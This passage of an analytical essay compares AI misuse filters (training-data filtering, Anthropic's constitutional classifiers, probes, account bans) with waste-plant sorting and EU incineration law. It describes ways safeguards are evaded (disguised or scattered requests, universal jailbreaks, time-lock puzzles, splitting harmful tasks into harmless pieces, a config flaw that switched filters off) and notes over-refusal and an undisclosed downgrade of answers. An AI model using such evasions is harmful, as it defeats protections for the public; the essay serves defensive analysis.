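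The unfiltered model's 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent that random choice would give, so it may reflect confusion as much as bad intentions learned from science fiction. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking action. Their filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems facing such decisions, whereas many of the added documents described an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

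### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer who filters out a dangerous subject will usually still want the model to decline questions about it, since otherwise it may invent an answer. Rathi and Radford examined whether their models without medical knowledge could learn this. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

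The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other questions notably more often. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents but did not train their models as chat assistants, so it is unknown whether those models would also refuse ordinary requests so often.

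Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. This works for medicine, whose vocabulary the model has hardly seen, but not for toxicity, because a hateful sentence can consist entirely of everyday words. Filtered models could also distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have trouble getting such a model to answer questions about neurology while refusing questions about infectious disease.

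The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than their 4chan model before correction, but more toxic after it. Removing discussion of AI likewise reduced misaligned choices before any further training. Filtering can therefore weaken a disposition directly while making later correction less effective. Tice and colleagues saw a hint of the same trade-off. After fine-tuning, their model trained with added stories of badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one.

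The trade-off is more favourable for dangerous facts, because a model that lacks a recipe cannot supply it even if its refusals fail. Tice and colleagues accept that this also applies to some text about AI, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored.

### What else the filter removes

A filter that removes a dangerous subject also removes knowledge that people need for other purposes. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of training data, their models scored slightly lower in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other sciences. The loss could matter more for vaccine researchers and security teams, whose work requires much of the same knowledge as an attack. Abusive text is also useful for training, because moderators need software that recognises it. Li and colleagues' models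 became better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose.

Word lists can also remove harmless text about particular groups of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned people with entries in a public database. One filter removed any sentence containing a word from the list of offensive words used by C4's creators. It removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3 per cent of those naming Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities, the figures were 3 per cent for women and 1.6 per cent for men.

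The effect on the whole collection was small. If each removed sentence mentioned one person, women's share of all mentions fell from about 21.5 to 21.2 per cent, so most of the imbalance predated filtering. Two filters that selected text resembling Wikipedia or popular web pages removed far more material overall, and a larger share of the sentences about men than of the sentences about women. But a database of notable people may miss the worst cases. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an earlier study by Dodge and colleagues, which linked C4's filtering to a loss of terms that describe groups facing discrimination.

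Mistakes of this sort are hard for outsiders to find. A user whose request is wrongly blocked may complain, but nobody notices a missing training document. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their filters. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can remove information on purpose. A keyword list is enough to remove a historical event from the data, and a classifier can remove a viewpoint. If other developers train on the filtered collection, they unknowingly give their models the same gap.

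### The price of discarding data

Removing text also leaves less to learn from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* measures this effect for quality filters, which remove material such as repetitive or non-English pages, but does not study filters for hazards. The experiments used about 670 million tokens of raw web text and five filters that kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of it. For the smallest model, four of the five filtered datasets gave better results than the raw text, however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave better results than all five. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

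For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that training on raw text would start to outperform training on text from one standard filter at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. Below that scale, quality filtering should still be worthwhile.

Hazard filters discard much less than quality filters. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in a web collection that quality filters had already cut by about 98 per cent. They made up the shortfall by training on some of the remaining documents twice, as did Tice and colleagues. Earlier research cited in *A Bitter Lesson* found that repetition brings diminishing returns only after about four passes, so the loss of general ability was probably slight. It could be greater in a narrow field such as virology, where there is less text to repeat.

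The benefit from scrambled documents is a concern for hazard filtering, because a large model that can learn from such text may also learn something from the damaged or partial passages that a filter misses. The experiments measured only how well models predicted ordinary text, so they do not show whether a model could put together a working procedure from those passages.

### Where the removed text goes

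Filtering a document out of training data protects one model but doesn't change the amount of hazardous text in the world. The document usually stays on the web, where people can read it, a model with a search tool can fetch it, and another developer can train on it. By contrast, a battery that a household hands in goes to a treatment plant, which recovers some of the metal and contains the rest, so the battery can no longer start a fire in anyone's bin.

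Filtering can also gather dangerous text in one place. The removed pile contains a much higher proportion of dangerous documents than the web does, much as fly ash contains a higher concentration of metals than household waste. Anyone trying to restore a filtered model's knowledge would find the pile a useful start. Publishing a filtered collection can reveal what was removed. C4 was released in versions with and without filtering, so anyone can compare the two and extract the missing text. That does little harm when the filter targets swear words, but if a developer did the same with a filter for weapons text, anyone could use the comparison to find the dangerous documents.

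Maini and colleagues' rewriting method is the nearest equivalent to waste treatment, since it turns harmful documents into usable training text. It suits hateful material, which can keep its historical content when placed in a new context. A weapons recipe is dangerous because of its details, so a safe rewrite would have to leave out most of what made it informative.

### A fuller model for vetted users

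Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users one with the missing knowledge. The company could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the removed text, rather than starting from scratch. They expect this to be fairly cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtered protein models could be restored at low cost, which supports the first expectation and casts doubt on the second, unless the attacker has trouble getting the data.

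Two models may not be enough, since a virologist has no need for hacking skills. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a single model with removable parts. Each layer of their network has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

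where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module work together. The training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge should collect in the module. On general text, a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it. The company can then switch on only the modules that a particular user is cleared for.

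Roland and colleagues built a version with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data would have, with little loss of other abilities. Four modules allow 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model. The method also did far better than filtering when only some of the specialist text was labelled, as is usual with a filter that misses things.

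The modules resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the number in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks. The complete model also has to exist somewhere, so a thief who copied all its weights would get every module. A developer releasing open weights would have to publish only the core, and outside researchers with a legitimate need would depend on the developer for access to the modules.

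Waste managers have a similar arrangement, in which specialised plants accept hazardous loads that municipal plants turn away. Such a plant destroys a drum of solvent by burning it, but a vetted user can copy a model's answer and pass it on. The protection therefore depends on how well the company chooses its users and whether they keep their accounts secure.

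## Screening what users send to a deployed model

A company that limits its most complete model to vetted users must still decide what everyone else may ask its public model. If the public model contains dangerous knowledge, the company decides on each request, usually with classifiers that run alongside the model. Most of the detailed public figures on these classifiers come from Anthropic, which uses them to protect its Claude models.

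*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built one such system. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allowed explanations of school chemistry and blocked help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote example requests and answers for each category, and software translated, rephrased and disguised them. The researchers added harmless requests and fine-tuned language models to tell allowed content from blocked content. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

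The input classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier runs while the model is writing, because users expect to see the answer as it is written. After every token, it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its screening system, offering up to $15,000 for a way of getting answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, tested automatically on chemical weapons, blocked over 95 per cent of disguised requests of kinds held back from its training, while the model on its own refused 14 per cent. The later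 version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues did not show that a single system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and add so few refusals.

### Scoring the request and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier did not recognise it. They could also obtain answers that looked harmless without the question. These disguises tend to make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent on a set of hard science questions, but only 49 per cent under one disguise and 32.3 per cent under another. Because the two scores differed, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may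 find disguises that impair the model less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. It took half as much computation again to run, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10 per cent of the traffic, to the exchange classifier without blocking any itself.

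In the final version, the first check is a linear probe of the model's own internal signals. The model has already computed these signals in order to answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. By the researchers' example, it needs about one twenty-thousandth as much computing per token as a small separate classifier. The software averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word does not stop an answer. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

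final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The errors of the probe and the separate classifier overlapped less than the errors of two separate classifiers did. Reading the model's internal activity is therefore one way to reduce the blind spots that two text filters tend to share.

Paid attackers tested each version with eight forbidden questions. The table counts high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

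| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well supported, but the gain in security is less certain because attackers found so few weaknesses. If the final system were as easy to break as the original, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of attackers finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts. The bounty rules and questions also differed for some of the versions. No paid attacker found a method that got all eight answers from the final version. However, experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools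 and considerable effort, found such methods for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement looks smaller against the Cunningham team's rebuilt version of the older design, which refused only 0.073 per cent. The final rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of that traffic on for further checking, and the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges.

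OpenAI also screens in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology, and one that uses more compute then examines those that do. OpenAI's first stage screens for a topic, whereas Anthropic's probe screens for attempts at evasion. A topic is probably harder to hide, but screening for it covers many more innocent people.

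### A million wrong blocks

Even small error rates produce many errors when a service handles enough requests. Suppose a company receives a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, and its filter has 99 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The filter would miss 100 harmful requests and wrongly flag about a million harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,900 | 100 |
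| Harmless requests | 999,990 | 998,990,010 |

The filter misses 100 harmful requests and blocks about a million harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of its blocks are correct. If staff spent a minute checking each block, they would need about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

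Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 500,000 blocks in a billion requests. If 10,000 of the billion requests were harmful, at most 2 per cent of the blocks would be correct. Anthropic has not published the true share of harmful requests, which could be higher or lower than in this example.

Low precision matters more to people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to stop, such as virologists, who may be wrongly blocked every day. The average user would be wrongly blocked once in a thousand requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though they had set all of them to the same refusal rate on general conversations.

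Checking in stages limits the harm from false positives, because a second classifier can clear most of the people the first one flags. As with two-stage filters for training data, this lowers recall somewhat.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

A company can also make each wrong block less costly. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering a harmful one and C the cost of blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile when

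p × H > (1 − p) × C

When p is small, cutting C to a tenth makes it worth blocking requests that are about a tenth as likely to be harmful. Anthropic lowered C in Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, by having a less capable Claude model answer any request that a classifier flags. A student whose innocent question about cells is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

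Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the subjects that trigger this fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and the development of leading AI models. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. On tests of hacking, Mythos 5 scored far above the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. This would be expected if the classifiers caught most of the test tasks and Opus 4.8 answered them. Such tasks are openly about hacking, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers catch disguised requests.

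Anthropic first set the biology classifier to block almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them to release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses, which it described in detail, and retrained the classifier. In testing, fallbacks to the weaker model on biology fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

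Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a miss rate with the announcement. The 85 per cent figure therefore measures convenience, and the change in security is unknown. The arrangement also protects only to the extent that the fallback model lacks the dangerous ability, and Anthropic has already replaced that model with a more capable one.

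Critics of Fable 5 complained about its safeguard against AI development. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, at launch, the model gave people worse help with some of this work without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the 319-page system card, but users saw no notice when their requests triggered the safeguard. Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that the company with the best model should be the one to stop using it for such work. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Its change log lists the fallback to an Opus model as part of the correction, so the original safeguard may have weakened answers by some means other than switching to Opus.

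An undisclosed downgrade is worse than a refusal for an honest user, who may trust a poor answer or blame their own work. But if the downgrade is disclosed, an attacker also learns that the filter has caught the attempt and that they need to try something else.

### An opponent who tries again

If a filter misses a share m of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

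1 − (1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 1 per cent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and about a 63 per cent chance in 100. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, the most that the later system of Sharma and colleagues allowed in automated testing, the attacker has an even chance after 14 attempts.

A text filter's recall depends partly on how hard people are trying to defeat it, and a user whose message is blocked can reword it and try again. A waste sorter's recall may decline as people throw away new kinds of gas cylinder, but nobody designs a cylinder to get into the furnace, and one that is pulled off the belt does not come back in a different shape. A waste plant can therefore treat last month's recall as a fair guide to next month's.

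Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who repeats much the same request may fail every time, because the filter recognises what the versions have in common. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than independence would predict. The single high-risk weakness in Anthropic's final system was found after 30 hours of work, and expressing it as one in 198,000 attempts makes it look rarer than it would to a patient attacker.

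One success may also be too little to do harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions. If the novice needs ten answers, makes up to 100 independent attempts at each, and the screen misses 1 per cent of attempts, the chance of getting all ten is about 1 per cent. With up to 500 attempts at each, the chance rises to about 94 per cent, but the novice would receive around a thousand refusals on average, giving the company many chances to notice.

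Sharma and colleagues therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways to evade the filter that work on most questions in a subject. Someone who has one doesn't need hundreds of attempts at each question, and can share it with people who have never triggered the filter.

The company can respond by closing accounts. If it bans a user at the tenth blocked request, an attacker facing a 1 per cent miss rate has only about a 10 per cent chance of getting a request through before the ban. Using ten accounts would raise that chance to 63 per cent, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, for all kinds of violation, including use from countries it does not serve. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for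 every ten appeals. Most banned users did not appeal, so the share of mistaken bans is unknown.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Better training can lower a filter's miss rate, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient prompt filter can tell certain harmful requests from harmless ones.

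The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. A puzzle of this kind is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of computing to open, and no shortcut is known. The best-known design makes the solver square a number again and again, where each step needs the result of the one before. If a request hides its harmful part inside such a puzzle, and opening it takes time t, the filter fails whenever

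filter's computing time < t ≤ model's computing time

The model can solve the puzzle and act on what is inside. The filter can't distinguish the harmful request from many kinds of harmless ones, so blocking it would mean blocking those too.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, that the filter uses much less computing than the model, and that the filter can't see the model's weights or internal signals. Most importantly, it proves only that a model with this weakness can exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct behaves in a contrived way. They answer that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million through programs on the Ethereum network by using a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

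Ball and colleagues also show that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, the filter fails even with far more computing time. Filters that rewrite requests instead of rejecting them face a related limit. They also prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even a filter that runs longer than the model. This last result applies where harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only later. Instructions for a known weapon are easier to identify.

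A filter can still catch the ordinary requests that make up most misuse, since few people hide their requests in cryptographic puzzles. A company can give its filter as much computing power as the model, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful would still need the untrusted model. A company can also let the filter read the model's internal signals, as Anthropic's probe does. The theorem does not cover such a filter, but this doesn't prove that the probe works. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to be part of the model itself. That goes further than their theorem, because an imperfect filter may still be worth having.

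### Harmful answers from harmless parts

A different limit applies even if a filter classifies every single answer correctly. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a harmful result w that someone can put together from separate pieces:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Each e is an answer that the filter rightly allows, and S is the plan for combining them. If the user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, neither w nor S reaches the filter. Higher recall would not help, because the filter already classifies each piece correctly. Filters on training data have the same problem when dangerous knowledge is scattered across harmless documents, but here the user chooses the pieces.

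The argument assumes that the user knows the plan, or can get it from somewhere, and knows which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this is often untrue. A person who can divide a dangerous project into harmless questions and assemble the answers correctly already has much of the expertise the filter is meant to withhold, so the method helps a skilled attacker more than a novice.

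Software may be closing that gap. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) used one language model to divide up questions and assemble the answers, while another model, protected by filters, answered the parts. On multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, this method got more information out of the protected model than a standard automated jailbreak did, and set off the filters less often. Answers to such questions are much easier to piece together than a laboratory procedure.

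The 2024 paper also proves that any defence that limits this kind of leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. A harmless question can also be part of a harmful plan, so a company that withholds the answer from an attacker withholds it from everyone else who asks. One defence the researchers analyse withholds answers at random, more often when a question could reveal more.

The earlier paper also shows that no filter can correctly determine what every program would do when run. This follows from Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and imperfect filters can still be useful, as antivirus programs are. The paper also shows that if a model can accurately follow instructions to answer in a private code, an output filter without access to the code can't tell whether the text conceals something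 harmful. An exchange classifier weakens this attack because the request it checks may contain those instructions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, without concluding that companies should give up on filters. Security engineers routinely manage risks they can't eliminate by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time. A company could also permit only requests and answers it has approved in advance, but this would turn the model into something like a reference book.

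Monitoring requests over time is the most direct way to catch a harmful plan split into harmless parts, because fifty requests viewed together may reveal a plan that no single request does. The company has to keep those requests to do this. Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on a report the company published that month. Anthropic said it had caught several attackers using stolen accounts only by looking across many requests. The change affects customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, some of whom may handle medical or legal records. Keeping requests also doesn't help when a user spreads the questions over several companies' models.

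### Matching known images and recognising new ones

The filters described so far have to recognise new material. For some hazards, a company can instead compare each item with a list of known ones, which is much easier. Technology companies do this with images of child sexual abuse. Software reduces each known image to a short code, called a hash, and checks whether an uploaded file produces a code on the list. Because people have already confirmed what the listed images show, matching raises few false alarms. It can't find unlisted images, so companies add a classifier for new material.

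From January to June 2026, 12,614 of Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, came from matching and 2,018 came from the classifier. Another 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than Anthropic's published total of 15,079.

Matching produced about six times as many reports as the classifier, but known images may not have been six times as common, because reports include only the images each method caught. Assuming that each report concerns one image and that matching catches 99 per cent of known images, users uploaded about 12,700 known images and matching missed about 130. If the classifier catches half of all new images, it caught 2,018 and missed the same number. If it catches a tenth, it missed about 18,200, and new images were more common than known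 ones. The published figures are consistent with either rate.

Screening for weapons requests depends almost entirely on recognition. A company can list known documents, but users write requests in their own words, and a small change of wording defeats an exact match. The closest equivalent to exact matching in waste sorting is the magnet, which reliably picks out steel but never aluminium.

Accounts of disrupted misuse also include only the cases that were caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, five of the case studies concern biological weapons. These cases are good evidence that some people try to misuse the model and that Anthropic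 sometimes catches them. An increase in such cases next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

### Traffic that went round the filter

A filter's recall applies only to the requests that reach it. For the service as a whole,

overall recall = share of harmful requests that reach the filter × the filter's recall

If a company screens 90 per cent of harmful requests with a filter that has 99 per cent recall, it catches about 89 per cent of all harmful requests. Raising recall to 99.9 per cent would add less than one percentage point, while screening the remaining traffic would add almost ten.

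In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest public account. Anthropic pays outside firms to have people talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, none of this traffic passed through the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The outside firms had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many firms could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

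The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts and had no record that would have shown the blocking was off. By contrast, the instruments in a waste plant's stack are separate from the filter, so they can still detect the dust when a filter bag tears.

The conversations were saved, so Anthropic could examine them afterwards. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written and flag high-risk transcripts. Of the 1,197 it flagged, 757 were produced by Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 transcripts chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, though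 a handful of conversations might have had a harmful use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short and weapons work would take sustained help.

This is reassuring, but the review has two weaknesses. First, staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged or that came from the exercises, so the result depends on how well that model recognises disguised misuse. Second, Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of the firms, and that a job testing the safeguards would have been enough. Such a person's misuse during the exercises would have looked like ordinary work. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged ones, finding no misuse in the 30 would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about 35 cases among the 378.

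In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

Nobody had to outwit a classifier in either case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) suggests there is a good chance that people who claim to have got past such filters avoided them instead of fooling them. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a problem. Thousands of hours of attacks on a classifier may therefore reveal little about ways around it.

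Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Its February report had not considered the contractors' platforms. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies have avoided such gaps or have not yet found them.

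## Does the waste-plant precedent support screening AI data?

A defender of upstream screening could argue from waste plants to AI in five steps:

1. Sorting waste before burning has made burning safer.
2. Sorters can recognise hazards item by item.
3. Operators know how much hazard remains after sorting.
4. When less hazard goes into the furnace, proportionately less harm comes out.
5. AI training data and user requests are like waste in these respects.

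The argument's conclusion is that upstream screening can make a powerful AI model acceptably safe. This would not quite follow even if every step were true, because sorting could make burning safer without making it safe enough. The argument also needs a standard of acceptable safety. The law sets such a standard for waste plants, regardless of how well they sort.

### Which likenesses matter

Waste and web text both arrive mixed and in bulk from millions of people, and both contain a few dangerous items among many harmless ones. But even a long list of similarities can be worthless as support for an analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats an example from Peter Achinstein. Having the same colour relates swans to one another in the same formal way that having the same length relates lines. Swans of the same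 colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that lines of the same length do.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two cases, such as a rubbish bag and a web archive both having mixed contents. Vertical relations connect features within one case, as when taking batteries out of waste lowers the mercury in the flue gas. Hesse required that the two cases share observable properties and that the vertical relations be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the second case was known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the first.

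Bartha thinks these requirements are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with the electricity in his laboratory. Metal points attracted that electricity, so he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but his argument was still good. Bartha therefore asks for a clear connection, in the first case, between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over to the second. He also asks that no critical difference break this connection in the second case. John Norton, another philosopher, argues that only the facts of each case can show whether an analogy works, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists.

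Courts handle precedents in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The duty of care depended partly on the customer having had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the rule to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, despite the differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer. Another court would not extend it to a workman injured by a faulty crane. He could have examined the crane and knew of its defects, so his case lacked a condition on which the rule depended.

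### Safer burning and recognisable hazards

The measurements only modestly support the claim that sorting has made burning safer. In the Ontario tests, sorting had no clear effect on stack emissions, and at the Chinese plant, gas cleaning lowered dioxins far more than sorting did. A defender of sorting can reply that screening waste also prevents explosions and keeps out mercury that the plant would otherwise have to catch.

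This reply supports the claim for hazards that come in recognisable objects or that gas cleaning handles badly. But at most plants, emissions are low largely because of equipment after the furnace. The nearest AI equivalents are the filters that check a model's answers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch those off. Developers therefore most need to filter training data when they release open-weight models, and the waste-plant precedent supports filtering least in that case.

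Recognising hazards item by item is also hard, even in waste. Sorters can spot a car battery but not traces of metal spread through garden waste, and the danger of a text can depend on who reads it. A developer can avoid judging each document by removing a whole subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did in biology, but this is more like turning away all garden waste than picking out batteries. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues find that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

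### The remainder and the harm it does

Even waste-plant operators don't know how much hazard remains after sorting. Staff at a municipal plant often learn of a missed gas cylinder when it explodes. The plant can still keep its emissions low because instruments in the stack measure them, regardless of what was burned.

An AI developer who relies on a filter alone has no equivalent of a waste plant's instruments, and so needs to know how much hazardous material the filter missed. Sampling can put an upper limit on that amount, but only for hazards the checker would recognise, and the filter is most likely to have missed hazards that are disguised.

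Hesse's example of heat conduction, which physicists once modelled on the flow of a fluid, bears on the claim that harm falls in proportion to the hazard removed. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. A furnace conserves mercury but not dioxins, and a model does not conserve dangerous knowledge. For example, the image model trained on no pictures labelled unsafe still produced some.

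A defender can still rely on the precedent if removing more hazardous material reliably reduces harm, even if not in proportion. The biology experiments suggest that it does for detailed facts that a model cannot easily infer. The benefit is harder to predict, however. An operator who keeps 90 per cent of the mercury out of the furnace can expect 90 per cent less to come out, but a developer who removes 90 per cent of the dangerous documents has to train and test the model to measure the effect.

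### Whether AI data and requests are like waste

Two differences between screening AI data and sorting waste look critical in Bartha's sense. A model keeps what it learns from a document that screening misses, and a user can reword a blocked request.

A defender could answer that the first difference affects only the training filter and the second only the input filter. A developer who used both filters could then use each to make up for the other's weakness. This works only if the filters miss different things, but developers may build both from similar classifiers. It also does not work for open-weight models, because their users can remove the input filter.

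The argument therefore fails as stated. Its most serious problems are that nobody knows how much harmful material a filter misses, and that harm may not fall in proportion to the amount removed. But waste plants have both problems too, and they manage them by measuring their emissions.

### How EU law judges a plant

The main EU law on waste incineration, the Industrial Emissions Directive (amended text, EUR-Lex, 2024), regulates both what an incinerator accepts and what it emits.

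A plant's permit lists the types of waste it may burn, and the operator has to determine the weight of each type before accepting it. For hazardous waste, the permit also limits the content of chlorine, heavy metals and other pollutants. The operator has to check the papers, take representative samples where appropriate, and keep them for at least a month after burning the waste, so that investigators can examine them if something goes wrong.

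However, the directive does not set a share of hazards that a municipal plant must sort out. It mentions treating waste beforehand only as a step to take "if necessary" to limit unburnt material in the ash. The plant's main obligation is to keep its emissions within limits, including these:

| Pollutant | Limit per cubic metre of gas | Minimum measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | 10 mg, daily average | Continuous |
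| Hydrogen chloride | 10 mg, daily average | Continuous |
| Sulphur dioxide | 50 mg, daily average | Continuous |
| Carbon monoxide | 50 mg, daily average | Continuous |
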